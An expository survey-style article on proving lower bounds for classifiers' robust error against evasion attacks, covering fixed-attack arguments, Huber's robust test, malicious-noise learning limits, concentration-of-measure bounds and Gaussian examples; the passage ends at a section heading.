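# Proving a Classifier Optimal Against the Strongest Attacker: Lower Bounds on Robust Error from Explicit Attacks

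## Robust error and the argument from a fixed attack

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "3" or "7" to an image of a handwritten digit. An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Such attacks on neural networks became widely known around 2014. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of the early ones, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal recounted in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019).

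The record of broken defences leaves open how much of the remaining error is avoidable. If a defended classifier still errs on three attacked inputs in ten, a better one may exist, or three in ten may be the lowest error any classifier can achieve against that attacker. Distinguishing these cases requires a lower bound, a number that every possible classifier's error must reach or exceed. One way to obtain a bound is to specify a single attack and calculate how often even a classifier designed for that attack must err. If some classifier errs no more often than that against every permitted attack, the classifier is optimal and the bound cannot be raised.

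### The setting

Suppose that pairs of inputs x and labels y come from a probability distribution P, and that the designer of the classifier knows P exactly. The second assumption favors the designer, so a lower bound on error proved under it also holds for a designer who must learn from a finite sample, which adds error.

We follow Bhagoji and colleagues and write N(x) for the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. Usually N(x) contains every input within some distance ε of x, where ε is the attacker's budget. The distance can be Euclidean (an ℓ2 attack) or the largest change to any single coordinate (an ℓ∞ attack). In an ℓ0 attack, the budget limits how many coordinates change but not how much each one changes. If N(x) contains only x, there is no attack and the problem is ordinary classification.

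One round goes like this. A pair (x, y) comes from P. The attacker sees both, picks some x′ from N(x), and passes x′ to the classifier h, which has to name y without having seen x. The score is the 0-1 loss: 1 if h(x′) differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The robust error of h is its average score when the attacker always picks the worst permitted input:

R(h) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ]

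So h gets a pair (x, y) right only if it returns y everywhere in N(x). With two classes and a distance budget ε, the classifier divides the input space into two regions, and the attacker succeeds on every input that lies in the wrong region or within ε of the boundary.

The optimal robust error, R\*, is the smallest value of R(h) over all classifiers (strictly, the infimum, since a minimum need not exist). These include every function for which the error is defined, with no limit on size or computing time. R\* is a useful benchmark because a lower bound for all classifiers also holds for any narrower family, such as neural networks, as García Trillos and García Trillos point out in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025). A classifier that reaches R\* is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, for instance in *Adversarial Surrogate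 Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025).

The formula requires the classifier to return the label of the original x, even if x′ would more naturally carry another. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) compares this with a definition in which the correct answer is the true label of x′. The true labelling rule then has zero error at every budget, so there is no positive lower bound to prove. Under the definition used here, even the true rule can err, because the attacker may move an input across the true boundary. For two classes and a distance budget, the robust error can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart, as Pydi and Jog note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022). The convention is reasonable as long as the budget is too small to change what a person would see. With a large budget it becomes odd, because the attacker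 may in effect redraw a 3 as a 7, and the classifier is then marked wrong for answering "7".

### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

The maximum in R(h) is inside the average, so the attacker chooses x′ knowing the input, its true label and the finished classifier. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) describes the attacker in the same terms. The strongest attacker also knows P, but it doesn't need P when it can inspect the classifier, because it only has to look for a point in N(x) where h is wrong.

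An attack strategy is a rule, possibly random, that takes x and y and returns some x′ in N(x). Write E(h, a) for the error of classifier h when the attacker follows strategy a. The robust error is then the largest value of E(h, a) over all strategies, and the optimal robust error is

R\* = min over h of max over a of E(h, a)

R\* is the value of a game in which the designer commits to a classifier h and the attacker replies with the strategy that maximizes its error. In the reversed game, the attacker commits to a strategy a first, and the designer replies with the classifier that has the lowest error against it. The value of the reversed game is max over a of min over h of E(h, a). This value never exceeds R\*, because the designer does at least as well choosing h after seeing a as choosing it before.

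Against a published classifier, the attacker gains nothing by randomizing, since some particular x′ is always at least as damaging as a random one. Randomizing can help an attacker who has to announce a strategy in advance, because the designer can plan for a predictable change, and random changes can make it harder to tell what the input was.

Pydi and Jog showed that widening a Borel set by ε can produce a set that is not Borel, so R(h) can be undefined unless one chooses the class of admissible sets carefully. In Euclidean space, working with Lebesgue measurable regions avoids this problem.

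### The proof

The Bayes error B(Q) of a distribution Q of inputs and labels is the smallest error any classifier can reach on Q when nobody alters the inputs further.

Start with the lower bound. Fix any attack strategy a. Applying it to pairs from P produces pairs (x′, y) with a new distribution, P_a. For every classifier h,

R(h) ≥ E(h, a) ≥ B(P_a)

The first inequality holds because the output of a always lies in N(x), and the worst point of N(x) is at least as bad for h as that output. The second holds because E(h, a) is the ordinary error of h on the distribution P_a, and no classifier has a lower error on P_a than the Bayes error B(P_a). Since h was arbitrary, R\* ≥ B(P_a).

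*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) states this bound as a lemma with a two-sentence proof: the right-hand side is the error of the best classifier designed with knowledge of the attack strategy, and in general the classifier is designed without that knowledge. The bound is valid even if the attack a is poorly chosen, but it will then be low.

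The bound also covers classifiers that randomise their answers to keep the attacker guessing. Once the attack is fixed, the designer faces an ordinary classification problem. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that randomising cannot lower the minimum error in that problem.

The upper bound needs no proof at all. R\* is the smallest robust error, so the robust error of any particular classifier is at least as large. Together,

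B(P_a) ≤ R\* ≤ R(h) for every strategy a and every classifier h.

Suppose B(P_a) = R(h) for some strategy a and classifier h. Then R\* equals both. No classifier has a smaller robust error than h, because R\* is a lower bound on robust error, and no strategy a′ yields a larger Bayes error than a, because B(P_a′) cannot exceed R\*. E(h, a) lies between B(P_a) and R(h), so it has the same value. The pair is therefore a saddle point, meaning that no other strategy increases the error of h and no other classifier has a smaller error against a.

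When the ends differ, the difference bounds how far the classifier is from optimal. If a classifier has robust error 0.33 and an attack has Bayes error 0.30, the classifier is within 0.03 of the best possible robust error, R\*, even if R\* is unknown. Some results prove only that the difference goes to zero as the number of coordinates grows, which makes the classifier optimal in the limit.

In practice one guesses a classifier and an attack, then checks whether the classifier's robust error equals the lower bound given by the attack. Pydi and Jog did this for several one-dimensional distributions and found that the best classifier was easy to guess. The attack, which in their version is a rule for pairing inputs of one class with inputs of the other, was harder. The argument above does not guarantee that a classifier and an attack with equal values exist, but for two classes a theorem of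 Bhagoji and colleagues does, under mild conditions.

### Bayes error and total variation distance

Using the bound requires computing the Bayes error B(P_a). For any number of classes, the best classifier for a known distribution predicts the most probable label given the input, and the Bayes error is the average of one minus that label's probability. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses this formula for an unrelated purpose, to make published data useless to anyone who trains on it without permission.

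With two equally likely classes the formula becomes a distance. Let q₊ and q₋ be the probability densities of the altered inputs in the two classes. At each point z a classifier must answer +1 or −1. If it answers −1 it errs on the inputs of class +1 that land there, which contribute q₊(z)/2 to the error. If it answers +1 it contributes q₋(z)/2. The better answer costs the smaller of the two, so

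B(P_a) = ½ ∫ min(q₊(z), q₋(z)) dz

The integral measures the overlap of the two densities. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event. The event with the largest difference is the set where q₊ exceeds q₋, and from this it follows that the overlap equals 1 − TV. Hence

B(P_a) = (1 − TV(q₊, q₋)) / 2

If the altered classes never overlap, TV is 1 and the Bayes error is 0. If they have the same distribution, TV is 0 and the Bayes error is ½, which is what guessing achieves. A good attack is therefore one that makes the two classes look alike. Nothing in this aim refers to a particular classifier, its decision boundary or its gradients. (When one class is more common than the other, one multiplies each density by its class probability before taking the smaller. The idea is the same, but the plain total variation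 distance no longer gives the answer.)

### An example in one dimension

Let the two classes be equally likely. Inputs of class +1 follow the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1,1), and inputs of class −1 follow N(−1,1). The attacker may shift any input by up to 0.5. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

Without an attack, class +1 has the higher density exactly where x is positive, so the best classifier returns the sign of x. It errs on class +1 when a draw from N(1,1) falls below zero, which has probability Φ(−1) = 0.159. By symmetry, it errs equally often on class −1, so the Bayes error is 0.159.

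For the lower bound, suppose the attacker moves every input by 0.5 towards the other class, so that x′ = x − 0.5 if the label is +1 and x′ = x + 0.5 if it is −1. The altered classes follow N(0.5,1) and N(−0.5,1). Their total variation distance is 0.383, so their Bayes error is (1 − 0.383)/2 = 0.309, which is Φ(−0.5). Therefore, no classifier has a robust error below 0.309.

For the upper bound, consider the sign classifier. The attacker can make it misclassify an input of class +1 exactly when that input is at most 0.5, since only then can a shift of 0.5 bring it down to zero. A draw from N(1,1) is at most 0.5 with probability Φ(−0.5) = 0.309, and by symmetry the error on class −1 is the same. The upper and lower bounds are therefore equal, so the optimal robust error is 0.309, and both the sign classifier and the shift are optimal. This example follows from a more general result for normal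 distributions in any number of dimensions. Kumano (2026) gives a self-contained proof of that result in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, and credits versions of it to earlier work, including that of Bhagoji and colleagues.

A designer who knows about the shift can't undo it by adding 0.5 back, because the direction of the shift depends on the label, which the classifier has to predict. If the attacker moved both classes to the left, the designer could move them back, the total variation distance would not change, and the bound would stay at 0.159. Much of the attacker's strength here comes from knowing y. An attacker who saw only x could, for instance, send every input between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero and leave the others alone, which gives a bound of 0.188.

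The same calculation works at other budgets, with the attacker always using the full shift up to 1.

| Budget | Class means after the shift | Total variation distance | Optimal robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0.683 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and −0.75 | 0.547 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.197 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a budget of 1, half the distance between the means, the altered classes coincide and no classifier does better than random guessing. The sign classifier stays optimal up to that point, as Pydi and Jog showed for any two normal distributions on the line with equal variance. In this simple case the same classifier is best with and without an attack, but that need not hold in general.

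At budget 0.5, class overlap accounts for 0.159 of the 0.309 error, and the attacker adds the remaining 0.150. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the error added by the attack from the ordinary Bayes error in a much more general setting, where the worst-case added error also remains even if the designer knows the distribution.

### Attacking one trained model

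Most published attacks on neural networks instead take one trained network and search for permitted inputs on which it fails. Bhagoji and colleagues also did this, to compare trained networks with their theoretical bound. They trained networks to tell two classes of images apart and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. They noted that this measured error is only a lower bound on that network's robust error, since a better search might find more failures. It also establishes nothing about other networks, because even if one network fails on every attacked input, another trained on the same data could fail on few.

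The one-dimensional example shows how different the two tasks can be. Suppose an attacker targets the sign classifier, moving an input by 0.5 across zero if that makes the classifier wrong and otherwise leaving it alone. This strategy is optimal against the sign classifier, producing an error of 0.309, the same as shifting every input. But it is a very poor fixed attack. After it has acted, every input between −0.5 and 0 belongs to class +1 and every input between 0 and 0.5 belongs to class −1, because the attacker has moved all the others out. A designer who knows the strategy can reverse the classifier's answers in that strip and make no mistakes there. The Bayes error of the altered distribution is only 0.067, less than half of what it was before the attack.

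The attack shifts every input, even when the shift doesn't increase the sign classifier's error. For example, it moves an input of class +1 from 4 to 3.5, where the classifier is still right, and another from −1 to −1.5, where the classifier was already wrong. These shifts keep the two altered distributions similar enough that no other classifier can do better.

A claim about every network has to be derived from the altered distribution. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, did this for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated that certified robust accuracy (the share of inputs on which one can prove that no permitted change causes an error) can be at most 67.49%. The best existing method had reached 62.84% in 2023. Unlike with two normal distributions, nobody can write down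 P for photographs, so the accuracy of this limit depends on how well the data are modelled.

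## Earlier lower-bound arguments, 1965 to 2018

The argument from a fixed attack predates its use on neural networks. In the 1960s, statisticians used it to derive a test whose result a few bad measurements cannot overturn, and around 1990, computer scientists used it to prove a limit on how much corrupted training data a learner can tolerate. A different argument, based on the geometry of high-dimensional space, appeared in 2018, after small changes to images had fooled many networks. Unlike the older arguments, it assumes that the classifier already makes some errors when nobody attacks it.

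### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

Suppose a sample of n observations comes from one of two known densities, p₊ or p₋, and a statistician must say which. The usual method takes the likelihood ratio p₊(x)/p₋(x) of each observation, multiplies the n ratios together and answers +1 if the product exceeds a threshold. With the right threshold, no test makes fewer errors on data that follow p₊ or p₋ exactly. Real data often don't, and one observation with a ratio near zero or infinity can then outweigh all the others. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed to clip each ratio at a lower limit k and an upper limit K before multiplying:

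π(x) = max(k, min(K, p₊(x)/p₋(x)))

In Huber's model, each observation comes from the correct density with probability 1 − b and from a distribution the attacker chooses with probability b. This attacker changes a few observations by any amount, unlike an evasion attacker, who changes every input slightly.

The attack that proves the clipped test optimal turns p₋ and p₊ into

q₋(x) = (1 − b) · max(p₋(x), p₊(x)/K)

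q₊(x) = (1 − b) · max(p₊(x), k·p₋(x))

where k and K take the values that make each density integrate to 1. In class −1 the attacker puts all the replaced observations where p₊ is more than K times p₋, so that they look like strong evidence for class +1. In class +1 the attacker does the reverse. Statisticians call q₋ and q₊ the least favourable pair. Dividing one by the other gives q₊(x)/q₋(x) = π(x), so the clipped test is simply the ordinary likelihood ratio test for this pair, and no other test has a smaller error against it.

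It remains to show that no other attack does more damage to the clipped test. For an observation from class −1 and any threshold λ from k up to K, the attacker wants π(x) to exceed λ as often as possible. A clean observation does so with probability P₋(π > λ) and a replaced one with probability at most 1, so the overall probability is at most (1 − b)·P₋(π > λ) + b. Under q₋ it reaches this bound, because every replaced observation falls where π equals K. For thresholds outside this range, π(x) either always or never exceeds λ, whatever the attacker does. The same attack is therefore the worst at every threshold.

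This also holds for samples of any size. One can pair each draw from q₋ with a draw from any other permitted distribution so that the draw from q₋ always has at least as large a clipped ratio. The product of n clipped ratios is then at least as large too. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, add that the attacker gains nothing by making the observations depend on one another, as long as each stays within the permitted set given the others. The clipped test and the least favourable pair therefore form a saddle point.

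For the normal distributions N(1,1) and N(−1,1) of the earlier example, the likelihood ratio of x is e^(2x). If the attacker controls a tenth of the observations, K is about 3.97 and k about 0.25, so clipping has the same effect as replacing every x above 0.69 with 0.69 and every x below −0.69 with −0.69. A single reading of −1 is then enough to cancel a faulty reading of 50, which would take fifty typical observations from class −1 without clipping.

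With one observation and equally likely classes, the clipped test returns the sign of x. Its largest possible error is 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 = 0.243. The Bayes error for the pair q₊, q₋ is exactly the same, so the bounds match.

As b grows, the two altered densities come closer together and at some point coincide. That point depends only on the total variation distance TV between p₊ and p₋. If the two classes are to end up with the same density, it must lie above both (1 − b)p₊ and (1 − b)p₋, and the lowest function that does so has total mass (1 − b)(1 + TV). A density has mass 1. The attacker can therefore make the classes identical as soon as (1 − b)(1 + TV) is at most 1, which means

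b ≥ TV/(1 + TV)

For N(1,1) and N(−1,1), the distance is 0.683 and the contamination limit is 0.406. Above that limit, no test does better than a coin toss, however large the sample. Fauß and colleagues give an example with normal distributions of means −2 and 0 and variances 4 and 16. These are closer together, at a distance of 0.39, and the test breaks down at about 28% contamination. The worst outliers in that example fall in the same range as the clean data and resemble the other class, so a search for extreme values would miss them.

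In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen gave a general condition under which the method works. For each event A, let v(A) be the largest probability the attacker can give A. Under mild conditions, a least favourable pair exists if v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B, a property that makes v a "2-alternating capacity". Huber's contamination model has this property, as does the model in which the attacker may pick any distribution within a fixed total variation distance of the correct one. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, added a third case, in which the attacker can only delete observations selectively, and gave the pair explicitly.

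Many other sets of permitted distributions lack such a pair. Fauß and colleagues explain that if the attacker may choose any distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common measure of how far one distribution departs from another), the worst choice generally changes with the threshold and the sample size. An optimal test may still exist, but one has to look for it separately for each threshold and sample size.

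The statistician must also know b, and the results are sensitive to its value. Bringing the sum of the two error probabilities below one tenth takes on the order of 1/H² observations, where H² is the sum (or integral) of (√q₊ − √q₋)². Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed distributions on only three points for which a tiny relative increase in b multiplies this number by a factor that grows without limit as b shrinks. On similar examples, if a test assumes a value of b that is slightly too small, the sum of its two error probabilities tends to 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than guessing. Overestimating b is safe but can require far more observations.

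Huber's paper also gave no way to choose the thresholds for a prescribed rate of false alarms. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, supplied a version of the test that does, and that lets the statistician stop at any time. Another practical complaint is that a test built for the worst pair is slow when the data are easier than that. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, built a test for data with finitely many possible values that guards against every distribution within a given distance of the null hypothesis, yet adapts to whatever alternative the data follow. As the permitted rate of false alarms goes to zero, it needs no more observations, to leading order, than a test designed with knowledge of that alternative. This doesn't contradict Huber's theorem, which concerns only the worst case.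 Likewise, matching bounds on robust error don't rule out a classifier that does better against weaker attacks.

Clipping also has a descendant in the study of adversarial examples, where truncation serves as a defence against ℓ0 attacks.

### Corrupted training data

Huber's statistician knows both densities, but a learner has to infer them from examples, and an attacker can corrupt those examples instead of the inputs that arrive later. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked what share b of the examples an attacker must control to make learning to a given accuracy impossible. From here on, ε stands for that accuracy, which requires a classifier with error below ε on the positive inputs and below ε on the negative ones.

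Their learner works in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. An unknown rule, the target concept, labels every input as positive or negative. The learner knows a class of concepts that contains the target, but knows nothing about the distribution of inputs. It can request positive or negative examples, and it must succeed with high probability for every target in the class and every distribution. On each request, with probability b, the attacker can substitute an arbitrary input. The attacker knows the target, the distributions and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

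The lower bound needs two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and four inputs, one for each combination of labels. If c₁ is the target, positive inputs are u with probability ε and v with probability 1 − ε, and negative inputs are w with probability ε and z with probability 1 − ε. If c₂ is the target, u and w trade places. When the learner asks for a positive example, the attacker substitutes the missing input, which is w under c₁ and u under c₂. The learner then sees the following frequencies among its supposedly positive examples.

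| Input | Label under c₁ | Label under c₂ | Frequency if c₁ is the target | Frequency if c₂ is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | + | − | (1 − b)ε | b |
| v | + | + | (1 − b)(1 − ε) | (1 − b)(1 − ε) |
| w | − | + | b | (1 − b)ε |
| z | − | − | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree when b = (1 − b)ε, that is, when

b = ε/(1 + ε)

The negative examples agree at the same value, with the roles of u and w reversed. For ε = 0.1, this gives b = 0.091, and the learner sees u and w about 9.1% of the time each and v about 81.8% of the time, whichever concept is the target. More examples can't help, since both targets produce the same data. The learner must still label u, and either label misses the required accuracy for one of the targets. If it answers "positive" and the target is c₂, it errs on a share ε of the negative inputs. If it answers "negative" and the target is c₁, it errs on a share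 ε of the positive inputs. An attacker who controls more than ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can produce the same effect by leaving some of them uncorrupted.

This is Huber's breakdown point again. The distributions of clean positive examples under c₁ and c₂ have total variation distance ε, and substituting TV = ε into TV/(1 + TV) gives Kearns and Li's limit. The bound applies to any class that contains two such concepts, as nearly every class of interest does, and it holds regardless of the learner's computing time. Asking separately for positive and negative examples was a popular convention at the time, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) notes in restating the theorem.

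The attack does much more damage than random mistakes. If each label is wrong independently with some probability below one half, many classes can still be learned to any accuracy, because the mistakes average out over enough examples. A malicious attacker can concentrate all the errors on the rare inputs that distinguish one concept from another.

Kearns and Li used the same method to show what a learner loses by requesting only positive examples. They took t concepts and t inputs such that each concept excludes exactly one of the inputs, and let the attacker supply the excluded one. The tolerable share of bad examples is then below ε/(t − 1). For conjunctions of n yes-or-no attributes or their negations, it is below ε/(n − 1). With 101 attributes and ε = 0.1, the learner can tolerate less than one bad example in a thousand.

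In the other direction, they proved that a classifier that nearly minimizes its disagreements with a large enough sample reaches error below ε if b is less than ε/4. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees success when b is below 0.025, while the lower-bound argument guarantees failure from b = 0.091. Learning is still possible close to the limit, but it takes many examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a share b = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of concepts can label in every possible way. Halving Δ, the distance to the limit, quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

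The limit also assumes that the classifier gives a fixed answer on each input. A learner that labels u and w by tossing a coin errs on them only half the time, so in the construction above its expected error is ε/2 for both targets. The exact constant in this theorem therefore doesn't hold for randomized classifiers, although Kearns and Li wrote that their results do. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives the best possible error for fixed answers as about b/(1 − b), which is the Kearns–Li limit solved for the error, and shows that no learner of any kind can beat half of that. It also gives an algorithm that comes within any γ of the lower value using on the order of d/γ² examples. Earlier algorithms either reached only 6/7 of b/(1 − b) or needed more examples than there are possible inputs. Solved for b, the limit for randomized classifiers is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 0.167 at ε = 0.1.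 The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) quotes this version.

A stronger attacker could look at the whole clean sample and choose which examples to corrupt, instead of getting a random selection. This choice hardly matters if the learner has unlimited computing time, since minimizing disagreements still gives an error proportional to b. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice also gives the attacker almost no advantage against polynomial-time algorithms that must work for every distribution of inputs. If such an algorithm can achieve error ε against random selection, then one can achieve error 1.01ε against deliberate selection at the same b.

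For a single known distribution, the answer is the opposite. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most of cryptography does. For any factor r, they construct a class that efficient algorithms can learn when the attacker controls a randomly selected share b of the examples, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy when the attacker chooses which share b/r to control. The algorithm that succeeds against random selection exploits contradictions. If the same input appears with both labels, at least one of the two examples must come from the attacker. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, deliberate selection reduces the share b they can tolerate by at most about a factor of two.

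Poisoning aimed at one particular test input is more effective than poisoning aimed at the average error. If some concept in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error on the targeted input is proportional to db. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that when no concept fits perfectly, the best achievable error exceeds that of the best concept in the class by an amount of order √(db), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and one corrupted example in a thousand (b = 0.001), db is 0.01 and √(db) is 0.1. Only randomized learners achieve this, since an attacker can drive a deterministic learner's error on the target close to 1 with little poisoning. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can see the learner's random bits.

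### Small error regions in many dimensions

After 2014, researchers turned to attacks on a finished classifier, and several groups tried to explain why small changes to an input so often succeed. Gilmer and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues, and Mahloujifar and colleagues published one kind of explanation in 2018, and Dohmatob followed in 2019. Their results all use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions, most of the probability lies close to any region that isn't extremely improbable. If that region is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, most inputs lie near an error.

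The normal distribution gives the cleanest statement. Let the inputs of a class follow a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, let A be the region where the classifier mislabels them, and let A_r be the set of points within Euclidean distance r of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

P(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + r)

where Φ, as before, is the standard normal distribution function. The proof rests on a fact about shapes: among all regions with a given probability, a half-space grows the least when one expands it by r. For a half-space the calculation is one-dimensional. The region where the first coordinate is at most t has probability Φ(t), and expanding it by r moves the boundary to t + r, so the new probability is Φ(t + r). Setting t = Φ⁻¹(P(A)) gives the right-hand side.

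If the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an attacker with a budget of 3 can make it wrong on at least about 75% of inputs, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + 3) ≈ Φ(−2.33 + 3) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75.

| Budget r | Least robust error if ordinary error is 1% | Least robust error if ordinary error is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 37.2% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 46.4% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 81.9% |

Nothing in the table depends on the number of dimensions, but the same budget is smaller relative to a typical input when there are more dimensions. A standard normal vector with 10,000 coordinates has a length of about 100, so a change of length 3 is only 3% of the input's length, or 0.03 per coordinate if the attacker spreads it evenly. In one dimension, the same change would move an input from the middle of its distribution far into the tail. Cutting the ordinary error tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the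 budget that the attacker needs for a given success rate by only 0.76.

The bound can be exact. In the earlier example with N(1,1) and N(−1,1), the sign classifier's error region in each class is a half-line. Expanded by 0.5, it has probability 0.309, which is the optimal robust error.

The inequality proves that a nearby error exists but gives no method for finding it. When the error region is a half-space, the search is easy, because the attacker only has to move straight towards the boundary. When the region is irregular, finding its nearest points might in principle take more computing time than any realistic attacker has. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) rules this out for inputs whose n coordinates are independent. If the classifier errs on a constant share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attack can find errors by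 changing on the order of √n coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, that is around a hundred, up to a constant factor. The attack treats the classifier as a black box. The paper also proves a counterpart for training data. An efficient attacker who replaces on the order of √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a failure that had some constant probability nearly certain.

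### Classifiers with no ordinary error

The main objection to these bounds is that they derive robust error from ordinary error, so they are trivial for a classifier that makes no errors. If P(A) = 0, then Φ⁻¹(P(A)) is minus infinity and the right-hand side is zero for every budget. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguishes such results, which derive vulnerability from nonzero test error, from results that hold for every classifier.

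*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. In many dimensions, if a network misclassifies a small part of either sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error. But a classifier that checks whether an input's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 never errs, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it err. The optimal robust error is therefore zero for attack budgets below 0.15. The concentration argument still holds for imperfect networks. This is a reason to reduce ordinary error much further, but not to think robustness is impossible.

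Trained image classifiers make errors, so they satisfy the assumption, although nobody has shown that photographs concentrate as strongly as a normal distribution does. When the classes overlap, every classifier has at least the Bayes error, and concentration can turn this into a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier. For well-separated classes, the argument cannot establish a positive R\*, because it does not rule out a classifier with P(A) = 0.

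Concentration arguments can apply even to a classifier with no ordinary error if they are applied to the classes themselves. Suppose the inputs of both classes together follow one standard normal distribution and a classifier gives each of two labels to half of them. Each label's region then has probability ½, and expanding it by 3 covers at least Φ(3) = 99.87% of inputs. At least 99.7% of inputs therefore lie within 3 of an input with the other label, even if every label is correct. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses this idea for images that a smooth function generates from normal noise. However, a perfect classifier changes its answer only where the true label changes, so the change counts as an error only under the convention that the original label stays correct.

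Zero ordinary error does not guarantee robustness either. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this with small synthetic images. Images in one class contain a vertical line and have a small number *a* added to every pixel, and images in the other class contain a horizontal line and have *a* subtracted from every pixel. A linear classifier cannot use the lines, because the average of all vertical lines is the same image as the average of all horizontal lines, so it has to rely on the faint difference in brightness. For images of 10 by 10 pixels and *a* = 0.01, the best linear classifier makes no errors, yet changing each pixel by 0.01, a change of Euclidean length 0.1, is enough to flip its answer on any image. Random noise must be roughly ten times as long to flip the answer, because little of it points in the damaging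 direction.

A quadratic classifier can detect the orientation of the line, and on the smallest, four-pixel version of the task, an attacker has to visibly change the line to fool it. Fawzi and colleagues derived limits on the robustness of linear classifiers in terms of the distance between the class averages, and of quadratic classifiers in terms of the distance between the second moments. These limits hold however the classifier is trained, but each covers only one family, and the weakness they show in linear classifiers disappears with a more flexible classifier. The optimal-transport bound of Bhagoji and colleagues covers every classifier, including one that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs.

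## Two Gaussian classes: an attack by translation, 2019 onwards

In the one-dimensional example, the best attack moves every input towards the other class by the full budget, and the best classifier returns the sign of x. In higher dimensions, the attacker must also choose a direction. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that for two Gaussian classes of the same shape, moving every input in a class by the same vector is still optimal, and so is a linear classifier. The best direction depends on the budget, so the best classifier under attack can differ from the best one without an attack.

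### The lower bound

Suppose the two classes are equally likely and their inputs are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, with mean μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. The attacker may add any vector in βB to an input, where β is the budget (written ε in the first section) and B is a closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin and contains a small ball around it. These conditions cover ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks but exclude ℓ0 attacks, because the vectors with few nonzero coordinates don't form a convex set. Linear classifiers can do badly against ℓ0 attacks.

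The attacker picks one permitted vector z, subtracts it from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. Both moves are within the budget because the set of permitted vectors is symmetric. The altered classes follow N(μ − z, Σ) and N(−(μ − z), Σ), so the attack moves their centres without changing their shape.

To find the Bayes error, write m = μ − z. The best classifier for the altered classes returns the sign of mᵀΣ⁻¹x. On class +1 this quantity is normal, with mean and variance both equal to mᵀΣ⁻¹m. The classifier errs when the quantity is negative, which has probability Q(‖m‖_Σ), where

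‖m‖_Σ = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

and Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The Σ-norm ‖m‖_Σ is the length of m in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. Class −1 gives the same error by symmetry. The attacker wants this norm to be as small as possible, so let

α\* = min ‖μ − z‖_Σ over all z in βB

Then R\* ≥ Q(α\*), where α\* is the distance from μ to the set of permitted changes. If μ is a permitted change, α\* is 0 and the two classes coincide after the attack.

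### The linear classifier that matches it

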